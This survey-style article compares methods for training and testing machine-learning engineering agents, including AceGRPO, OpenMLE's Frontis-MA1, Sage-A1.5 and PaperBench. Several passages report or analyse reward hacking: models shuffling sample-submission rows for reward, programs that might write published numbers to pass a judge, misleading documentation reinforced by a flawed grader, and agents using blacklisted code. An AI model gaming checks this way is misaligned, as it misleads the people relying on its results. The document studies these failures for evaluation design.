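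Two months before SandMLE, *AceGRPO* sped up training in another way. It trains on 134 real competitions from MLE-Dojo with their data unchanged, but limits each training rollout to a single step. The model sees a task, the current program and the history so far, and writes one new program. A group of eight rollouts therefore needs only eight executions.

The starting points come from the model's own earlier work. Every execution creates a new training problem: a crashed program becomes a debugging problem, with its error message attached, and a working program becomes an improvement problem, with its score as the baseline. The system stores these in a buffer and picks from it according to how much the model could learn from each. Apart from limits that rarely matter, the formula is

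P = σ × (1 − μ)

where μ is the mean reward of the last eight attempts from that starting point and σ is their standard deviation. If four attempts crash and four earn 0.6, both μ and σ are 0.3 and P is 0.21. If all eight crash, σ is zero and so is P. If all eight earn about 0.95, P is close to zero because there is little left to gain. The chance of picking a starting point is proportional to e^(P/0.1) once the buffer is full, which makes the first case about eight times as likely as either of the others. The system also avoids problems that it has used in the last ten steps.

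The reward combines quality and progress. If s is the HumanRank of the new program and s₀ that of the previous one, a working program earns

R = 0.7s + 0.3 × (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀)

with the second term set to zero if the program didn't improve. Raising HumanRank from 0.60 to 0.80 earns 0.71, while a rewrite that stays at 0.60 earns 0.42. A crash earns nothing. In shorter test runs, the medal rate was 37.3% with this formula and 19.7% without the progress term, which is below the 27.3% of the untrained model.

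The full training run raised the medal rate of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 27.3% to 51.5%, or from 6 medals to about 11, averaged over three runs. HumanRank rose from 48.8 to 71.1, and the average number of steps to a first valid submission fell from 18.5 to 3.7. Ordinary GRPO reached a medal rate of 34.9%, and supervised training on 14,000 samples from the same training process reached 36.4%. Removing the buffer of intermediate solutions lowered the full run's medal rate to 45.5%, and removing the selective sampling lowered it to about 43%. The paper's main text gives 400 updates for all the reinforcement-learning runs, but its list of settings gives 520 for the main one, so longer training may explain part of the lead.

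This run needed a lot of compute because it used real data. It took two days, with 16 H200 GPUs for the model and 80 consumer GPUs to execute programs. If each program had a consumer GPU to itself, the 25,600 programs in 400 updates could run for an average of nine minutes each.

AceGRPO's 51.5% and SandMLE's 27.3% are not directly comparable because the test conditions differ too much. On the same competitions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won medals 31.8% of the time in SandMLE's tests and 60.6% in AceGRPO's. The gain from training is a better comparison. Training with AceGRPO won a 30B model about five extra medals, compared with three for SandMLE.

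### Is step-by-step training good enough?

In on-policy training, a model learns from the actions of its current version. Zhou and colleagues argue that earlier methods gave this up because full rollouts took too long, and so lost some of the benefits of exploration. They present SandMLE as the first system to make large-scale on-policy training on full rollouts possible for machine-learning engineering.

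The objection applies only partly to AceGRPO. The model writes the programs it learns from, but older versions of it created many of the starting points. AceGRPO's greater weakness is probably in planning, because it rewards each program immediately. A rewrite that lowers the score now but allows a much better model two steps later is treated as a mistake. SandMLE rewards the whole rollout, so it can reinforce such a detour, but it can also reinforce useless ones.

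Du and colleagues later combined elements of both on real competitions, in runs of up to 12 hours. They reward everything the model does between one experiment result and the next, and update the model while the run continues. The model may therefore change between writing the text and receiving the result. To account for this, the update weights each token by its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and excludes tokens whose probability has changed too much.

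With the correction for stale data, the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite rose to 72.7%, close to the 77.3% of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same scaffold. Without the correction it was 65.2%, though with a standard error of 5.5 points. GRPO on full rollouts reached only 56.1%, below the model's 62.1% before reinforcement learning, and the part of the system that updates the model spent 87.6% of its time waiting for data. Zhou and colleagues were therefore right that full rollouts on real competitions are a poor fit for ordinary GRPO, but correcting for stale data seems to be a workable alternative to shrinking the competitions.

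### What a 90-second program can't teach

During training, SandMLE stops any program after 90 seconds and excludes the whole rollout from the update, so the model is neither rewarded for a slow method nor penalized for misjudging how long one will take. In the final tests, each execution may last four hours, but training does not teach the agent to try an idea on a small sample first, save intermediate results, or decide whether to spend a quarter of the remaining time on a three-hour run. The number of steps also limits the agent. The 30B model improved when Zhou and colleagues raised its allowance from the 20 steps used in training to 30, but beyond that its history no longer fit in its context and it often repeated itself.

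Longer practice on real data can teach some of this. Du and colleagues report that, in a birdsong-recognition competition, their agent started with simple audio features, switched to a pretrained network, and then fine-tuned a larger one and adjusted its training schedule. The agent's AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.964, while that of the version without reinforcement learning rose from 0.60 to 0.88.

Tiny datasets also favour particular methods. With about 120 training images of artificial roads, measuring contrast and edges directly may well beat training a large neural network, because the hidden rule uses those quantities. Learning to look for such rules helps an agent with small tables of data, but it may be the wrong approach for a million photographs.

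Some of the most valuable methods in AI research look modest in small experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the scale of large training runs in 2017, the estimated gap was 77 times. An agent that ran the comparison for 90 seconds would see only a small part of the advantage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the related possibility that AI systems improving themselves with a fixed amount of computing power might keep finding better ways to do small training runs. Relying on small experiments is less of a concern for Kaggle competitions, where SandMLE's agents did carry over some skill to much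 larger datasets.

Real data is also messy in ways that a generator may not reproduce. SandMLE adds blur and noise, and *Fisher-R1* (2026), which trains agents to do statistical tests, adds missing and impossible values to its synthetic data. An agent can learn from this to check its data before using it. But these faults are all scripted, and real datasets have faults that no one thought to simulate, such as two hospitals recording the same measurement in different units. *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling* (Cai and Behl) and *MLE-Smith* both generate tasks around real datasets, which keeps more of these faults but gives up some control over running time.

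SandMLE's agent always writes a single new script. Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BuggyMLE* that engineers more often inherit a project with many files and have to change one part without breaking the rest. They had a language model insert bugs into working machine-learning projects and asked 14 models to repair them. The best result was 95% of projects repaired when each had one bug, and 9% at the hardest level, when each had around 50. Wu and colleagues also trained a nine-billion-parameter model on such repairs, and its success rate on SWE-bench Lite, a test of fixing ordinary software, rose from 24% to 33%.

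## Frontis-MA1: training on 5,758 generated competition tasks

In July 2026, Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University released OpenMLE, a system that automates turning real data into training tasks, whereas SandMLE invents small datasets to speed up practice. Its collection, OpenMLE-Gym, has 5,758 tasks, compared with a little over 200 in MLE-Dojo. The team used the system to train Frontis-MA1-35B, a 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6, and a 30-billion-parameter companion. They released the models and the code, but licences allowed them to share complete data for only 1,415 tasks. For the rest, they released only the scripts.

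### How a competition becomes a task

Given a competition's name, a program downloads the files. A language model lists them, inspects the columns and some sample rows, and uses this information and Kaggle's public records to write a task description. The model then writes two scripts. The preparation script splits the labelled examples into training and test sets and hides the test answers, and the metric script scores submissions. To check both scripts, the system prepares the data and scores the sample submission, a placeholder file that shows the required format. If something fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

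Because a task that runs can still be a bad one, another language model reads the description, the scripts and samples of the data. It judges whether the task makes sense, has enough data, makes real use of the original files and is hard enough. It also checks the data for leaks and labelling errors. The system keeps only the tasks that this model marks as "recommended".

The tasks come from three sources:

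- The team picked 156 by hand from existing papers and benchmarks.
- Another 3,362 start from datasets that people have uploaded to Kaggle. These come without a question, so the MLE-Smith pipeline has to invent one.
- The remaining 2,240 come from Kaggle competitions, where a person has already chosen the question and the metric. The team left out competitions that also appear in MLE-bench.

A language model therefore decided what to predict in 58% of the tasks. *Frontis-MA1*, the paper on the system, gives no error rate for the filter. In a similar effort, Du and colleagues built 160 tasks from Kaggle competitions with an automatic pipeline, and human reviewers removed six because of problems with the labels or the scoring. As a rough estimate, the same rate would make about 210 of the 5,602 generated tasks in OpenMLE-Gym faulty. The true number may be lower, because the Frontis filter also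 checks data quality.

The tasks cover tables, text, images and time series, but 87% of them are classification or regression. Such tasks give an agent plenty of practice at feature design and model selection, but much less at work that doesn't end in a file of predictions. The Frontis team acknowledges that its agents take part in only a limited share of AI development, and says the main thing missing is improving language models.

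### Draft, Debug, Improve and Crossover

OpenMLE is a scaffold that uses evolutionary search. It keeps a population of programs and builds mostly on those that do well. The model writes new programs through four operations. Draft writes a program from the task description alone, Debug repairs one that failed, Improve changes one that works, and Crossover combines two.

Each operation is a single response containing a complete program. The scaffold selects the next operation and the programs the model sees. Training can therefore reward one program at a time, as AceGRPO does, and the model practises the same four operations it later performs in the search. But it gets no practice at planning a 12-hour run, because the scaffold makes those decisions.

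Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the model to imitate 26,259 examples. Most came from GLM-4.7, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and about two-thirds were complete solutions written from scratch. For each task, the team ran many candidate programs and kept at most four of the best from each round of collection. They stopped early on easy tasks and used the saved computing time on tasks where good programs were rare.

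The other 9,014 examples are steps from evolutionary searches. The team kept a chain of steps only if it ended in a medal-level program. That final program also had to beat the starting program if the chain began with Improve, or both parent programs if it began with Crossover. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then removed steps that contributed nothing to the final program.

Its instructions also say to drop repairs that only avoid a timeout, for example by training for fewer rounds or on less data. Yet the Debug prompt in the final tests tells the model to make such repairs when a program has run out of time. Reducing a program's work to fit a time limit is a routine skill in machine learning, but the imitation data largely leaves it out, so the model has to learn it from the prompt and from reinforcement learning.

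### Choosing which program to work on

Half of the prompts in reinforcement learning ask for a new draft. The rest start from earlier programs, so the system has to choose which ones. If it always took the best program, the model would see little variety, and if it chose at random, it would waste time on dead ends. The system gives each program p a fitness

F(p) = reward + variance of its children's rewards + cooling

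with each term rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the task. The children are the programs that the model has already made from p. If some did well and others badly, there is still something to learn from p. The cooling term starts at 1 for a program without children and falls to 0 for the program with the most.

Suppose the best program has a rescaled reward of 1, but it has the most children and they all score about the same. Its fitness is 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. A program with a reward of 0.6, children whose scores vary widely, and a cooling term of 0.8 has a fitness of 0.6 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.4, so the system picks it 2.4 times as often. Improve and Crossover choose only from programs with a positive reward, and Debug chooses only from the others.

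The final tests use a different rule, a weighted sum of a program's score (1.0), its gain over its parent (0.6) and the novelty of its method (0.3). In a competition on detecting whale calls, this rule raised the chance of picking the sixth-best of ten programs from 10.5% to 17.1%. The scaffold picked it, and the new version became the best program so far. Its validation AUC was 0.99203, against 0.99187 for the previous leader, so the example is more useful for showing how the rule works than as evidence that it helps.

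### A scale that moves with the model

Scores from different competitions need a common scale before they can serve as rewards. HumanRank bases its scale on the human leaderboard, but most of the tasks built from datasets have no leaderboard. Fixed limits, such as 0 and 1 for AUC, are often much further apart than the scores of the model's programs, so a good program and a mediocre one get almost the same reward.

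OpenMLE takes its limits from the model's own results. After flipping the sign of metrics where lower is better, it sets the upper bound B at the best score so far on the task. It then takes the 16th-best score and moves a quarter of the gap further down to get the lower bound W. A program with score z earns

r = (z − W) / (B − W)

cut off at 0 and 1, with an optional exponent that can bend the scale. For example, if the best AUC so far is 0.84 and the 16th-best is 0.80, the lower bound is 0.79. Scores of 0.84, 0.82 and 0.80 then earn 1, 0.6 and 0.2. On a fixed scale from 0 to 1, the first two would differ by only 0.02.

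The bounds rise as the model improves, so a program that earned 0.6 early in training may earn nothing later. In this example, a working program with an AUC of 0.75 already earns nothing. Yang and colleagues and the SandMLE team, whose untrained models often failed to produce a valid submission, instead gave a large part of the reward for any valid one. Frontis-MA1 had already learned by imitation to write working programs, so its reward could depend mainly on quality.

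### Why the best attempt gets most of the credit

OpenMLE also replaces GRPO's formula for the advantage. For rollout i in a group, the new one, called the entropic advantage, is

Aᵢ = exp(b·rᵢ) / (mean of exp(b·rⱼ) over the other rollouts) − 1

where b sets how strongly the rule favours high rewards. The table shows the result for four rollouts.

| Reward | GRPO | Entropic, b = 5 | Entropic, b = 3.8 |
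|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.12 | −0.97 | −0.92 |
| 0.2 | −0.52 | −0.92 | −0.82 |
| 0.4 | +0.07 | −0.76 | −0.59 |
| 0.9 | +1.57 | +23.3 | +10.8 |

GRPO slightly reinforces the third rollout because it scores above the average. The entropic rule makes that rollout less likely and gives nearly all the credit to the best one. A cap on each update limits the effect of such large advantages.

The entropic rule suits a search because a search keeps only its best program. In the final tests, the standard OpenMLE scaffold tried about 45 programs per run. If one model's programs always score 0.6, and another's score 0.9 one time in ten and 0.3 otherwise, the first model has the better average, 0.60 against 0.36. But the second has a 99% chance of reaching 0.9 at least once in 45 independent tries. GRPO would favour the first model and the entropic rule the second. The second is better only if the scaffold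 can select the good program, which it has to do using validation scores that the programs compute from the training data.

In practice, the system chooses b separately for each group. It searches for the value that makes the weights exp(b·rᵢ) as uneven as they would be if half the rollouts shared all the weight equally and the other half had none. For the four rollouts above, b is about 3.8. The real groups have 16 rollouts, so credit usually spreads over several good programs.

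The search for b worsens GRPO's problem with close scores. If three rollouts earn 0.80 and the fourth earns 0.81, b rises to about 255 and the fourth gets an advantage of about +12, slightly more than the clear winner in the table and far more than GRPO's +1.73. The adaptive bounds add to the problem by turning small score differences into larger reward differences.

The Frontis team shows that the best reward in each group rose faster with the new rules than with the team's earlier reward. The comparison changes both the bounds and the advantage, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps.

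### Shuffled sample submissions

An appendix describes a case of reward hacking. In early experiments, mostly with smaller models, the reward on difficult tasks quickly levelled off at a very low value. The team found that some programs simply shuffled the rows of the sample submission and submitted the result. Because the file is valid, it earns a higher score than a genuine attempt that crashes.

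Adaptive bounds would make this trick more attractive. If every honest attempt at a task fails, only the shuffled files have scores, and the one that scores highest by chance sets the upper bound. That file then gets a reward of 1, the same as a first-rate program would get on an easier task.

To prevent this, the team had o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, check each program for reward hacking before running it. Programs that this judge flags get a reward of −0.5 and never run, which also saves computing time. Because the judge looks at the code and not the score, a shuffle that happens to score well can't pass on that basis. The team doesn't report how many hacks the judge missed, how many legitimate programs it flagged, or how often the model cheated afterwards. A model in training could also learn to write the same trick in a form that the judge doesn't recognise.

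The penalty is also weaker than it looks, because the entropic advantage can never fall below −1. If the −0.5 enters the formula like any other reward, replacing the crash in the table with a detected hack lowers that rollout's advantage only from −0.97 to −1.00 at b = 5. As long as one rollout in the group does well, training therefore discourages crashing almost as strongly as cheating.

The reward also has a more basic limit, which affects even programs that don't cheat. The team writes that it measures whether a program works and how well it scores, but not whether the idea behind it is promising, robust or worth more computing time. The system is therefore better at optimising solutions than at judging "which ideas deserve to be pursued". The fitness formula includes a few such judgments about where to spend effort, but people wrote it and training doesn't change it.

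### What training added and what search added

The Frontis team tested on MLE-bench Lite, with three runs per competition, 12 hours per run and one consumer graphics card. The scaffold hides the official test score from the model and submits the program with the best validation score.

| Model | Scaffold | Medal rate | HumanRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, untrained | OpenMLE-Evo | 39.4% | 58.3 |
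| Frontis-MA1-35B | OpenMLE-Evo | 60.6% | 76.5 |
| Frontis-MA1-35B | OpenMLE-Evo-Max | 71.2% | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 72.7% | 88.9 |

The first two rows differ only in the model, so comparing them isolates the effect of training. The untrained model won 26 medals in 66 runs, and the trained one won 40. The 30-billion-parameter companion model improved by a similar amount, from 34.9% to 53.0%. The larger model's 14 extra medals are spread over text, audio, images, tables and mixed data, so training is unlikely to have taught only a trick for one kind of task.

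These figures don't separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. Frontis-MA1-35B did better than GLM-4.7, the main source of its examples, which won medals in 51.5% of runs in the same scaffold. So training did more than copy the teacher's average performance. But picking the teacher's best programs could explain some of the advantage, even without reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues, who started from the same Qwen model, measured the stages separately and found that imitation accounted for 24 of the 35 points gained.

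The search scaffold also made a large difference. Frontis-MA1-35B reached 53.0% with AIRA-Evo, the scaffold that OpenMLE builds on, and 60.6% with OpenMLE-Evo. The gain came mainly from changing what the scaffold keeps in memory. OpenMLE-Evo stores a short record of each program's method, score and errors, and shows the model only the records relevant to the next operation. This cut the text the model had to process and write by 42%. The share of Improve steps that produced a new best program rose from 4.7% to 9.4%.

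OpenMLE-Evo-Max adds parallel search within the same total computing time. It also adds general advice that the team distilled from public competition material, excluding sources related to MLE-bench. Part of the rise to 71.2% may therefore come from this extra knowledge rather than from better search.

The two trained models gained 10.6 and 13.6 points from this upgrade, while GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3, which the team used without further training, gained 4.5 and 6.1. Perhaps a model benefits more from a search when it has practised that search's operations. However, the results of Frontis-MA1-35B had a standard deviation of 8.6 points across runs, and the table lacks the most useful comparison, the untrained Qwen model with OpenMLE-Evo-Max.

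The gap to GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on the measure. The gap in medal rate is 1.5 points, or one medal in 66 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol had only one run per competition. The gap in HumanRank is 7.6 points, which means GPT-5.6 Sol beats more of the human entrants on average. It also ran in Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, without a search built for Kaggle.

### Scores since July 2026

The Frontis team's survey of other systems included scores above 71.2%, all from untrained models in elaborate scaffolds. Du and colleagues later added tests of new models.

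| Model | Scaffold | Time and GPU per task | Medal rate on MLE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | MLEvolve | 12 hours, H200 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Famou-Agent 2.0 | 24 hours, A800 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MLExpert's | 12 hours, H200 | 77.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 12 hours, H200 | 77.3% |
| MLExpert | MLExpert's | 12 hours, H200 | 72.7% |
| Frontis-MA1-35B | OpenMLE-Evo-Max | 12 hours, RTX 4090 | 71.2% |

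The best small trained models are therefore within ten points of the top score. Their order here may not be right, because an H200 is far more powerful than the RTX 4090 used in the Frontis tests, where the team also capped memory at 12 gigabytes. Scaffolds also don't help every model equally. GLM-5.3 reached 77.3% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but 72.7% in the scaffold that Du and colleagues built for machine-learning work, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it was the other way round. However, each figure comes from one run, and the difference is a single medal.

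With 48 hours per competition, *Pro² Agent* won medals in 76.0% of the full set of 75 competitions, or 57 medals, 19 of them gold. This was a single run, so luck may have raised or lowered the count by a few medals.

Some published scores reflect human help as well as the agent's ability. In the MLE-bench Lite study reported in *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026), the developers could see the grades between rounds of work and adjusted the system in response. The medal count uses the best result on record for each competition. The paper states that this count doesn't estimate how a finished agent would do in one attempt, but a reader who saw only the percentage might assume it does.

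Top systems have a medal rate of 80% on the 22 competitions, so the medal rate does little to distinguish strong agents. HumanRank still separates them somewhat, and *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) uses it instead of the medal rate, calculated as it was for Frontis-MA1.

### Matching published scientific results

NatureBench tests whether agents can match results from papers in Nature and its sister journals. It has 90 tasks in six fields, such as predicting how a mutation affects a protein. The agent gets the data but not the paper's method, and a program outside its reach holds the test answers. The score is the relative gap to the published result

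g = (m − m_pub) / |m_pub|

where m is the agent's result and m_pub the published one, with the sign flipped if lower is better. An agent matches the paper if g is at least 0 and surpasses it if g is above 0.1.

The Frontis team used ten of these tasks, chosen to be moderately tractable, and allowed four hours for each. Du and colleagues later ran the same ten.

| Model | Scaffold | Matched | Surpassed |
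|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, untrained | AIRA-Evo | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, untrained | OpenMLE-Evo | 5 | 2 |
| Frontis-MA1-35B | OpenMLE-Evo | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, untrained | Claude Code | 4 | 0 |
| MLExpert | Claude Code | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 10 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 10 | 7 |

Training on competition tasks raised the number of matched papers from five to seven, while the better scaffold raised it from two to five. A gain of two tasks out of ten is weak evidence. On the protein task, Frontis-MA1 beat the published result by 11.6% and the untrained model beat it by 2.4%. That difference is more informative than the count of matched papers, which includes this task for both models.

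The best general models match the results of all ten papers without purpose-built search, so a larger model is still the better choice for someone who only wants the task done. The Frontis result matters because it suggests that practice on Kaggle-style tasks helps with data and metrics from laboratory science.

These tasks differ only modestly from the training tasks, though. They also supply a dataset and a metric, and most of the ten are classification or regression. *Frontis-MA1* calls its benchmarks third-party, but several of its authors, including the project leader Junlin Yang, also helped to create NatureBench. This overlap doesn't make the scores wrong, but a test by a group with no part in either project would be more independent.

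### Sage-A1.5 and training on both kinds of task

In October 2026, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained a model on competitions and scientific tasks together. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that combines several specialists, including one for machine-learning engineering. This specialist seems to be the MLExpert model of Du and colleagues, because the laboratory, the method, the starting model and all the MLE-bench Lite scores, including the margins of error, are the same.

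For the imitation stage, the laboratory used 412 recorded runs on Kaggle competitions and 224 on scientific tasks. It built the scientific tasks from papers in Nature-family journals, following the design of NatureBench but without its test tasks. If an agent's results got clearly worse after its best submission, the laboratory cut the recording off near that point so the model wouldn't learn to make a good solution worse.

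Reinforcement learning then used MLExpert's method of rewarding each stretch of work between two experiment results, called a window. The reward depends on the result at the end of the window:

| Result of the experiment | Reward |
|---|---|
| Crash caused by the model | −1.0 |
| No crash, but nothing to score | −0.6 |
| Valid, below the medals | −0.4 |
| Bronze or silver | 1.0 |
| Gold | 2.0 |

A valid submission gains 0.2 if it beats the previous valid one and loses 0.2 if it is worse.

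Frontis-MA1 compares 16 programs for the same prompt. The windowed method has no comparison group and uses the reward itself as the advantage, so it does not need to run the same situation many times, which is hard to do in the middle of a 12-hour run. But the sign of the reward then depends on the task's difficulty. A program that improves on its predecessor but still misses bronze gets −0.2, so the update makes it less likely. On an easy competition, a careless change to a gold-medal program still gets +1.8.

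The medal rate was 72.7% with the small bonus for progress and 66.7% without it. The bonus may therefore matter more than its size suggests, but each rate has a standard error of about three points, so the difference could be due to chance.

Sage-A1.5 learns from the specialists by attempting tasks itself while the relevant specialist rates each word it writes. In machine-learning work, this feedback can arrive before a compute-intensive experiment has finished. Sage-A1.5 won medals in 65.2% of runs on MLE-bench Lite, compared with 43.9% for Agents-A1, the laboratory's earlier general model. It won five fewer medals in 66 runs than the machine-learning specialist, and the Sage team acknowledges that combining the specialists loses some of their peak performance.

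These results don't show whether training on competitions helps with scientific tasks or the reverse, because the specialist trained on both. On the ten NatureBench tasks, the specialist went from surpassing no papers to surpassing five, while Frontis-MA1 went from two to three. The specialist's larger gain is consistent with scientific tasks teaching something that competitions don't, but the two models also differed in scaffold, teacher and training method. To settle the question, someone would have to train one copy of a model on competitions alone and another on scientific tasks alone, then test both copies on both kinds of task.

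Du and colleagues provide better evidence of transfer with two tests that resemble neither kind of training task. In one, the agent wrote a scaffold to help a small, fixed model, GPT-4.1-nano, solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The agent could try its ideas on the 2025 problems, and the researchers then tested the finished scaffold on problems from three other years. GPT-4.1-nano solved 23.3% of those problems with the untrained agent's scaffold, 38.1% with the scaffold written after imitation training, and 43.7% with the one written after reinforcement learning as well. The last scaffold calls GPT-4.1-nano 8.4 times per problem, compared with 3.5 for the imitation-trained agent's scaffold, so reinforcement learning may have taught the agent to call the model more often as well as to design better scaffolds. Each agent produced only one scaffold for the test.

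In the other test, the agent had to improve one component of a fixed research program, such as the rule a language model uses to fill in masked words. Training raised the average score across 12 tasks from 0.322 to 0.425. The trained agent did better on ten tasks, but four of them account for 87% of the total gain. Scores barely moved on most of the others, including one on compressing a network's weights after training.

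## PaperBench: paper replication graded against rubrics

An agent replicating a research paper has to reach the published results, but the paper leaves out many necessary details, such as how the researchers cleaned the data or when they stopped training. Unlike in a Kaggle competition, no single number can measure success, because an agent could come close to the published accuracy with the wrong method, or implement the right method and miss the number because of an unlucky random seed.

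People also find replication hard. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites one long effort that reproduced only 162 of 255 machine-learning papers without the original code.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) makes replication gradable by breaking the task of replicating 20 papers into 8,316 small pass-or-fail criteria.

### From a paper to a submission

The 20 papers were all chosen for talks or as highlights at ICML 2024, a large machine-learning conference. Starace and colleagues excluded pure theory and any paper that needed several machines, a closed model such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. They then contacted 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help write the grading criteria. These exclusions keep the tasks affordable, but they also rule out large training runs, which are central to the work of frontier laboratories.

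The agent receives the paper, a list of clarifications from its authors, internet access and one mid-range GPU, but never sees the grading criteria. It has to write its own code, and a blacklist for each paper rules out the authors' code and any other replication online. A simple program searched the logs for blacklisted addresses, and people reviewed the matches. Ten of 646 runs had broken the rule and received a score of zero.

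The agent submits a folder of code with one script that runs all the experiments. The evaluators copy the folder to a fresh machine and run the script there, so that results left over from the agent's own session don't count. They allowed 12 hours, but the agents' scripts took an average of 5.5 minutes, so few can have repeated a paper's experiments in full.

### The arithmetic of a rubric tree

The criteria for a paper form a tree. The root is the whole replication, its branches are the paper's main contributions, and each branch splits further until an expert could check a single criterion in under 15 minutes. Every item has a weight that reflects its importance relative to its neighbours. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the items below it:

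score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where each s is an item's score and each w its weight. The same rule applies at every level up to the root.

For example, an invented paper might propose a new optimizer and show that it trains an image classifier to a lower error than a standard one. An agent's submission could fare as follows:

| Branch (weight) | Criterion (weight) | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
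| Method (2) | The new update rule is in the code (2) | Code | Pass |
| Method (2) | The learning-rate schedule is in the code (1) | Code | Fail |
| Main comparison (3) | The code covers both optimizers (1) | Code | Pass |
| Main comparison (3) | Both training runs finish and log their errors (1) | Execution | Pass |
| Main comparison (3) | The new optimizer has the lower error (1) | Result | Fail |
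| Second dataset (1) | The code handles the second dataset (1) | Code | Pass |
| Second dataset (1) | The new optimizer wins there too (1) | Result | Fail |

The method branch scores 2/3, the main comparison 2/3 and the second dataset 1/2. The total is (2 × 2/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/2) / 6, or 64%. The agent loses 17 points on the main comparison and eight on the second dataset because it failed to show that the optimizer works, which is the point of the paper.

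### What the points pay for

PaperBench uses the same three types of criteria. Of the 8,316, 3,674 ask whether the code appears to implement something correctly, 4,076 whether a particular step runs, and only 566 whether a result matches the paper. Starace and colleagues included the first two types to give partial credit, much as SandMLE pays for milestones on the way to a medal. The first scores, from 2025, show how far the types can diverge:

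| Who attempted the papers | Code | Execution | Results | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| OpenAI's o1, with 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| Human experts, on three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score, 21%, in the main tests, which lasted up to 12 hours. It scored so low in the other two columns that about 20 of its 21 points must come from code criteria, which implies that these criteria carry somewhat more than half of the total weight. The agent had therefore written a fair amount of plausible code but reproduced almost nothing.

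The human experts were eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning. Three attempted each paper, and the figures are for the best attempt after 48 hours of work. On the same three papers, o1 scored 26.6%. It led at first, but its score mostly levelled off after an hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. Even the best human attempts earned less than a tenth of the weight given to matching the papers' results, so part of the difficulty is the time limit.

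### The judge and its price

An expert needs tens of hours to grade one submission, so Starace and colleagues used a judge model, OpenAI's o3-mini. It grades one criterion at a time, reading the paper and the most relevant files before marking a pass or fail. To validate the judge, people graded attempts at five papers by hand. Measured against their grades, the judge had an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.49. Grading one submission cost about $66 with o3-mini, while the larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830.

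Agreement was highest on criteria about whether results match (0.94) and lowest on criteria about whether code is correct (0.72), which earned agents most of their points. The result criteria may also have a loophole. The judge sees the output of the fresh run but not the source code when grading them, so a program that writes the published numbers to a file might pass. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out loopholes and recommend testing judges with deliberately deceptive submissions.

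A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, skips the fresh run and grades only the code criteria. It needs no GPU, and grading costs about $10. However, o1's scores on the two versions correlated at just 0.48, so a good Code-Dev score is fairly weak evidence that the code would work.

### Scores in 2026

Code-Dev scores have risen a lot. In 2025, o1 scored 43.4%. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports 73.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, just above the 73.5% of the rival system DeepCode. That is about what the human experts' code scored, although the human figure covers only three papers.

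Scores on the full benchmark are harder to compare over time because evaluation setups differ. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) gives agents 24 hours per paper and uses GPT-5.4 as the judge, while OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.2-Codex uses a ten-paper subset.

Newer tests put more emphasis on reproducing a paper's finding. Salunkhe and colleagues took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another large conference, and chose one target result from each in advance, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. Their judge traces each reported number to the run that produced it, and a number copied from the paper reduces the score to zero. The judge agreed with human graders about as well as PaperBench's did, with an F1 of 0.82.

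The best of four agents reproduced 15% of the papers that had no released code. The best rate rose to 41% for papers with code, data and trained weights all available. None of the agents used the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so these rates probably understate what was possible in 2026. Failed attempts used an average of only 29% of their computing budget, so lack of computing time wasn't the main obstacle. The most common mistake was to implement the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

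*PaperBenchX* (2026) tested frontier models on 93 replications in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available credit on average, but it scored above 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 tasks. On 71 of the 93 tasks, no agent reached that threshold. Agents often built and ran a reasonable simulation but failed to produce valid evidence for the paper's claim. Even much better models therefore still earn partial credit on most papers without fully replicating them, at least outside machine learning.

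### When the rubric becomes a reward

A judge that makes occasional mistakes can be good enough for a benchmark, because many of the mistakes cancel out, but in training they don't. Suppose four attempts at a paper each deserve 0.50, but the judge gives one 0.60 because its documentation describes an experiment that the code never runs. GRPO then makes such misleading documentation more likely, and increasingly so if the judge keeps rewarding it. Hiding the rubric from the agent, as PaperBench does, offers limited protection, because the agent gradually learns from thousands of rewards what the judge will accept.

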